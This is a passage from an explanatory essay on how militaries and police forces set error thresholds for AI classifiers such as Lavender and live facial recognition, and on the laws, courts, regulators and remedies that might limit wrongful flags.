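The researchers think military training and lessons about AI may explain the gap, but don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77% right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser, especially one described as well trained. The statistical adjustment for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

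The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure looks unreliable because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with what the person had already said, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds isn't rejecting advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine versions, 702 people should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 that the study counts.

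The figures for bad advice have the same problem, because a participant who starts with the wrong answer can't switch to it. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, bad advice overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a tenth of the cadets'.

#### From aircraft to suspects

These experiments may make human review look better than it is in police work. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, so they had their own opinion to defend. British police operators start with faces that the software has already picked out. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on matches, as one would expect from that order of work.

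The advisers in the experiments were also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a better classifier's mistakes, since someone who has just approved 30 correct matches in a row may hardly look at the next one.

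Training reviewers may not help much if their superiors have already decided how many errors to accept. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's names, and think the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. They also note that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. An officer who follows such procedures isn't showing automation bias, and a test of individual judgement wouldn't detect the problem.

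### Does it matter who bears the error?

*Weighing Lives in War* is the experiment that comes closest to the question of who bears the error. It varied the nationality of civilians killed in a fictional American operation in Afghanistan, and Americans were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. The victims were bystanders, not people the army had mistaken for militants, but the preference could easily carry over to misidentification.

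The preference for one's own side is also stronger in some countries than in others. In a survey in the United States, Britain and Israel, Valentino and two co-authors found that Israelis were significantly more likely than the others to put protecting their own soldiers ahead of avoiding foreign civilian deaths. Respondents who were more nationalistic, or who believed that soldiers hadn't consented to risk their lives, were also more likely to hold this preference. The people most willing to accept a low threshold for flagging people may therefore see it as protecting conscripts, not as harming foreigners.

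Neither study tests the effect of political voice. American civilians, unlike Afghan civilians, can vote, but they are also the respondents' fellow citizens, and respondents may simply care about them more. Victims can't punish respondents to an anonymous survey, so political voice can't affect the answers through fear of consequences. It does affect officials this way, because they may lose their jobs over a mistake.

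Researchers could test separately how sympathy for wrongly flagged people and those people's ability to object affect how much error is accepted. They could describe a classifier that wrongly flags 100 people, and vary whether those people are citizens or foreigners and whether they can sue. The participants should be officials who set thresholds because, unlike members of the public, they have careers to protect. None of the experiments described here uses this design.

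Even officials might choose a stricter threshold in a survey than in practice, because survey respondents don't hear complaints about the threshold they choose. British police chiefs dropped their higher threshold within a month when forces complained about lost leads.

A laboratory game could add some of the missing pressure. One player would set a threshold and earn money for every target caught, while each wrong flag would take money from another player. In only some rounds, the players who lost money could vote to replace the person setting the threshold. If thresholds were lower in the rounds without a vote, that would be direct evidence that political voice limits error, at least among people playing for small sums.

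## Laws, courts and inspectors that limit error

The people who set thresholds in armies and police forces answer to laws, and sometimes to courts and inspectors. If enforced, these checks could protect people who have no vote. But the main laws on misidentification set no numerical limit on mistakes. Armies do set numerical limits on how many bystanders a strike may kill, as the reported allowances in Gaza show, but they usually describe the certainty needed to treat someone as a target only in words.

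### How much doubt protects a civilian

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. This rule covers people a classifier is unsure about. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target.

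Governments don't read the rule literally. If they did, an army could never act on a classifier, because there is always some doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect troops. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross issued guidance asking for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which may be much less than a criminal court would want. Neither Britain nor the Committee gave its standard as a percentage.

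Lawyers also disagree about whether the required certainty should depend on how dangerous the target is. The cost formula supports a sliding scale, since a more dangerous target means a higher M and therefore a lower threshold. But the army itself estimates the danger, and its estimate is likely to be high just after an attack. A fixed standard is cruder, but the army would find it harder to weaken.

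Whatever the standard, it applies to each person separately. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy was an average over a whole list. If 31% of the names added last were wrong, as in the earlier example, an officer striking one of those men would have an almost one in three chance of hitting someone wrongly listed, however accurate the rest of the list was. Treating mistakes "statistically", as one Israeli officer described it, is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies to each person.

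Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol. Customary law binds states whatever treaties they have signed, but until 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A revision in July 2023 required commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets. This moved the burden onto the attacker but did not set how strong the evidence must be, so a commander could meet it with quite weak evidence.

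Israel's Supreme Court set a more demanding rule in a 2006 case on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about a suspect's identity and activities, an independent investigation after each attack into whether the army had identified the right person, and, in suitable cases, compensation for innocent victims. If the officers' accounts of twenty-second checks are accurate, such checks would be difficult to reconcile with that ruling.

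Criminal law adds little pressure to reduce error. Attacking civilians is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if the attacker means to attack civilians. An officer who sincerely believes a wrong flag will usually lack that intent, even if a more careful officer would have checked.

### Near certainty

In May 2013 President Barack Obama adopted an error limit for American strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones, in countries such as Yemen. Before a strike, officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. This was one of the strictest error limits any government is known to have set for people who couldn't vote in its elections. The government never publicly expressed near certainty as a percentage.

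The rule was adopted even though the victims lacked a political voice. In a speech that week, Obama said that military action abroad risks making enemies and affects foreign public opinion. Robert Gates had expressed the same fear of backlash about Afghanistan. American critics of the drone programme were also pressuring Obama.

The number of lives the near-certainty rule saved is hard to estimate, because civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan had already fallen a long way by the end of 2012, according to counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London organisation that tracked the strikes. The rule also did not prevent every mistake. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, because officials did not know they were there. The rule governed what officials believed before they fired, and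 hundreds of hours of surveillance had made them confident.

A president can also change such a rule without asking Congress. Donald Trump replaced it with looser rules in 2017. Joe Biden's officials later reviewed how those rules had worked and found that the plans for some countries kept near certainty for women and children but accepted a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", for adult men, according to the New York Times. This was presumably because men are more likely than children to be fighters, but it gave civilian men less protection than equally innocent women and children. Biden restored near certainty in 2022, and CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had lifted those limits again.

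#### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for hours and mistaken his errands for preparations for a bombing. The strike was subject to a standard of reasonable certainty. An Air Force investigator blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

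A year later the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce civilian harm. One of its aims was to prevent misidentification, partly by countering confirmation bias. Congress also wrote a new centre for civilian protection into law. The plan set no maximum error rate, but it paid for staff to look for mistakes and alert commanders to them.

American newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon, under its new secretary, Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the offices responsible. Congress could require the centre to exist, but making commanders listen to its staff was much harder. The Minab school strike came less than a year after those reports. If press accounts of an outdated record are right, the strike resulted from the kind of error such staff were supposed to catch, though nobody can show that they would have caught it.

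#### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty might not cover a system like Lavender, which proposes names for an officer to approve and doesn't fire weapons itself.

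### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law on the accuracy of classifiers, but it exempts systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore choose targets with software that would have to meet accuracy requirements if a police force used it.

Under the EU AI Act, many classifiers used by police and immigration agencies count as "high-risk". Their makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The appropriate level depends on the classifier's purpose, and the Act sets no maximum false positive rate. The public might not see the stated accuracy, because police and immigration systems go into a non-public part of the EU's register.

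The Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as facial recognition in a street, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border and immigration work, where a mistake can put someone in a cell. If both people look at the same pair of photographs, the second also adds less protection than the rule suggests.

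The accuracy duty and the two-person check were due to apply to these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025. Police can get exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The approval covers whether and where police may use the cameras, but police can usually choose the threshold.

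The Kentucky ruling against arrests based on an uncorroborated match likewise leaves the threshold to the police.

### Two British court cases

Britain has no Act of Parliament specific to facial recognition, so challengers have relied on human rights, equality and data protection law. Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its live cameras scanned him twice. He wasn't on a watchlist and the police hadn't stopped him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour.

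The force's policies didn't make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras, which left too much to individual officers. The force also lost on the question of bias because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges did not find that it was. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the force from its own duty to check.

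Bridges lost his argument that the cameras were disproportionate. The judges considered the effect on a passer-by who was scanned but not stopped to be negligible, and said the number of people affected didn't give it more weight. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, by Holgate and Farbey (2026), quotes their reasoning that this was a matter of judgment, not multiplication. A statistician would multiply a small risk by a million people to estimate the number of victims. The Bridges ruling wasn't about those victims, since the police had not stopped him, but its approach gives a court little reason to count them.

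#### What Thompson and Carlo did and didn't decide

Shaun Thompson, the London anti-knife-crime activist, had a stronger complaint than Bridges because officers had acted on a false match. The cameras near London Bridge had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued alongside him.

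The Metropolitan Police asked to pause the case over that stop while it reviewed its policy. It published a new policy in September 2024 and agreed to settle the original claim and pay Thompson. The case it won in April 2026 was about the new policy, and it never got a judgment in its favour on the stop.

Holgate and Farbey ruled that the new policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The policy limits the cameras to three kinds of operation, sets rules for watchlists and locations, and requires an officer to consider whether each use is proportionate. The claimants mainly objected that the police could still put cameras in almost any busy part of London. The judges refused to admit a statistician's estimate that the rules on crime hotspots covered up to 85% of the city, because it didn't help them answer the legal question.

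Thompson and Carlo did not ask the court to decide whether the cameras were proportionate or whether the force had met its equality duty. As the legal blog Inforrm points out, this left many questions about the cameras' lawfulness unanswered. The ruling therefore doesn't endorse any error rate. None of the policy's six conditions for using the cameras is a minimum score. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

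#### The threshold that moved

The judgment records that the Met raised its threshold from 0.60, which it had used from January 2020 until June 2024, to 0.62 for part of July and then to 0.64 from 25 July 2024. The force kept the higher setting, whereas police chiefs reversed their stricter threshold for photograph searches within a month.

Officers stopped Thompson in February 2024, the Met decided on a review in March, Thompson and Carlo sued in May, and the threshold went up in July. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but Holgate and Farbey give no reason for it, and advice from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is another possible explanation. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the NPL recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted it. The Met had commissioned the NPL to test its software for differences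 between groups, the kind of check that the Bridges ruling had found missing in South Wales. By forcing police to test their software, that ruling may have influenced the threshold more than the lawsuit over Thompson's wrongful stop did, although the public record can't settle it.

| Period | Met threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, rising to 0.64 in July | 2.1% of alerts |
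| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None of 453 |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

If 2.1% of the 453 alerts in late 2024 had been false, there would have been nine or ten, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the zero. POST gives figures for 2024–25 in which ten of 2,077 alerts were false, or about 0.5%. (It describes them as results at a threshold of 0.6, but the judgment shows that the Met had moved to 0.64.)

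The higher threshold may also have caused the cameras to miss some wanted people. The court's figures imply about 1.4 correct alerts for every 1,000 faces in the first period, and POST's figures imply roughly 0.6 per 1,000 in 2024–25. But the Met may also have used different watchlists or moved the cameras to places where fewer wanted people went. The force could measure the threshold's effect by rerunning stored test footage at both settings.

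#### More names, more mistakes

A force can also change the number of false alerts by changing the length of its watchlist, even if the threshold stays the same. In the laboratory's tests of the Met's software at a threshold of 0.60, about one innocent passer-by in 60,000 triggered an alert when the watchlist had 1,000 names, compared with one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. The Met's lists in 2023 and 2024 had between about 10,000 and 17,000 names.

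Holgate and Farbey cite those test results but seem to overlook that each name added to a watchlist makes false alerts more likely, because it adds another face that a stranger might resemble. Their reasoning that once a watchlist can find some people, adding others involves "no more or less intrusion on the human rights of innocent people" holds for scanning, since the cameras scan everyone anyway, but not for false alerts. A limit on the length of the list would therefore protect innocent people too, and a court could enforce it more easily than a similarity score.

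### Inspectors and the planned British law

Regulators can examine systems that no victim has challenged. The ICO audited five police forces and published its findings in August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The weak areas included training, record-keeping and checks for accuracy and bias.

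That is a good acceptance rate, but agreeing to check accuracy doesn't commit a force to any particular level. The ICO has stronger powers than making recommendations, including issuing fines and ordering forces to correct unlawful practices. But it applies broad principles of accuracy and fairness, so it would first have to argue that a given error rate broke them.

Essex Police itself made the clearest response to a possible problem by pausing its use of live facial recognition. Its last deployment was on 26 August 2025, before the ICO's auditors arrived in November. The force told Biometric Update, in *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, that early findings of an impact assessment had prompted the pause. In a later evaluation, the software found 94% of the Black men it was looking for and 86% of the white men at the tested threshold, a gap that wasn't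 statistically significant. A higher miss rate for white men is a difference in false negatives, but it also matters for fairness, because it makes guilty Black men more likely to be caught than guilty white men.

The government plans to replace what the Home Office's *Options assessment* calls a "patchwork" of oversight bodies. Under the proposals of November 2026, a new watchdog could ask a court to ban a force from using a technology if it broke the rules, and software would need independent tests for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also promises specific legal powers and duties for the bodies that use biometrics. The government is also paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. If each van scans as many people as before, the error rate would have to fall by two thirds to keep the number of false alerts the same.

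Nobody has yet said who would set that error rate. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Limits may be easier to enforce if they are in the law itself rather than a code of practice. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) warns that regulators usually can't enforce a code directly and have to rely on the legislation behind it.

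### Remedies and the costs they restore

An official who sets a threshold feels the loss of a missed target more than the harm to an innocent stranger. Reformers can correct this in several ways, which change different parts of the formula used to set the threshold.

#### Tracing the wrongly flagged

A duty to record every flag that officers act on, follow up its outcome and tell people when it was wrong would supply the information that the other remedies depend on. It would reveal F but would not determine how much weight F should get.

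Michigan's records made it possible to count its fraud software's mistakes, but some British police forces didn't record their facial recognition searches. POST notes that retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Without reliable records, nobody can tell whether there were earlier cases.

The police may object that telling people about a search could alert a real suspect. American wiretap law deals with this by delaying the notice. Courts must normally inform the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end, but can postpone the notice for good reason. Tracing doesn't prevent officers from acting on any flag, so it lets few real threats through, but the follow-up takes investigators' time. Tracing only a random sample would take less time but leave most of the wrongly flagged people uninformed.

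#### Publishing error rates

Publishing error rates makes agencies politically accountable again, because voters, journalists and rival politicians can punish them for bad ones. In Britain, most promises to reform police facial recognition came only after the bias in photograph searches became public. This is decent evidence that publicity gets a government's attention, but the promises haven't yet led to any known change in the threshold for those searches.

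An agency can make its published error rate look better by choosing a favorable measure. It might quote a false positive rate of 0.1% while most of its flags are wrong, or widen the definition of a suspect until few people count as innocent. Publishing the number of people flagged, the number later cleared and the definition of a correct flag would make this harder. Publication is least effective at protecting the people with the least political influence. Readers may not care about an error rate among foreigners, and some may see a long list of suspects as a sign that the agency is working hard.

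A criminal gains little from knowing that a camera's threshold is 0.64, but disclosing it could still let real threats through if bad publicity pushed officials to set it too high.

#### Paying compensation automatically

Compensation turns the harm to an innocent person into an expense. It can influence the threshold only if the agency that set the threshold pays it, and pays soon after the harm. The Australian and Dutch governments paid large sums, but years late and with taxpayers' money. By the time Australia paid, the officials the Robodebt inquiry criticised had long since made their decisions.

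The chance of payment matters as much as the amount. Suppose a police force owes £1,000 to each person it wrongly detains. If only 5% of them discover the mistake and claim, the average cost of a wrong detention is £50. If the force has to trace people and pay them without waiting for a claim, and it finds 80% of them, the average cost rises to £800.

Voluntary compensation schemes have a poor record. In 2020, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend $3 million on payments to civilians harmed in its operations. The Pentagon reported making no payments that year, although it acknowledged killing 23 civilians. An agency that must pay for every error it admits also has a reason not to admit any, so an outside body should decide who qualifies for payment.

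Compensation leaves more room for emergencies than a fixed limit does. Officers who fear an imminent attack can still act on weak evidence, and the agency pays if they are wrong. But no payment makes up for a death, and a rich state at war could treat compensation as a minor operating expense.

#### Having someone else approve the threshold

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of threshold away from the police, who lose leads when it is too high but are not the people wrongly flagged when it is too low. British police can currently lower a threshold without a judge's approval. The government's consultation asked whether some uses should need permission from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. An independent body would be less likely than a senior officer to give in when investigators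 complain about lost leads.

The technical work for such approvals already exists. NPL (2026), for example, tested live facial recognition software partly to help forces configure it fairly. A regulator could use results like these to approve a threshold together with a maximum watchlist length, and require a new test when either changes. There is little direct evidence that this would work in policing, because no British body has had that power. The closest precedent is the near-certainty rule, which presidents could impose on reluctant agencies but their successors could remove.

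PROBabLE Futures (2026), a research project on AI in policing, proposes making specified uses of AI an offence unless the police meet the legal conditions. That would give officers a personal reason to respect a limit. It could also make them afraid to use a system when it would help.

A fixed limit can let real threats through, as the loss formula shows, and this is the usual objection to it. In the earlier example, a missed target and a wrong flag each counted as a loss of 100, and each action as a loss of 20. The state therefore acted above a 60% probability of guilt (120/200) and flagged 320 targets and 120 innocent people. If the loss from missing a target rises to 500 and the other losses stay the same, the best threshold falls to 20% (120/600), and the same classifier flags 1,900 targets and 3,700 innocent people. A regulator who insisted on 60% would let 1,580 more targets go free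 but would also spare 3,580 innocent people, a benefit that officials are likely to forget in an emergency.

A limit on errors can allow for emergencies if the regulator defines them in advance and approves a lower threshold for flagging people during them. The lower threshold would expire after a few days unless someone outside the agency renewed it. The agency would have to state its reasons for using it and count the extra errors.

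Gikay (2026) opposes bans and moratoria on police facial recognition. The Met's cameras led to more than 900 arrests in one year, and Gikay argues that banning them would also have prevented the experience and testing needed to design good safeguards. This is a fair argument against a ban but a weaker one against an approved threshold, since a force can keep using its cameras and learn from them under a limit. The Met still made hundreds of arrests after it raised its threshold to 0.64.
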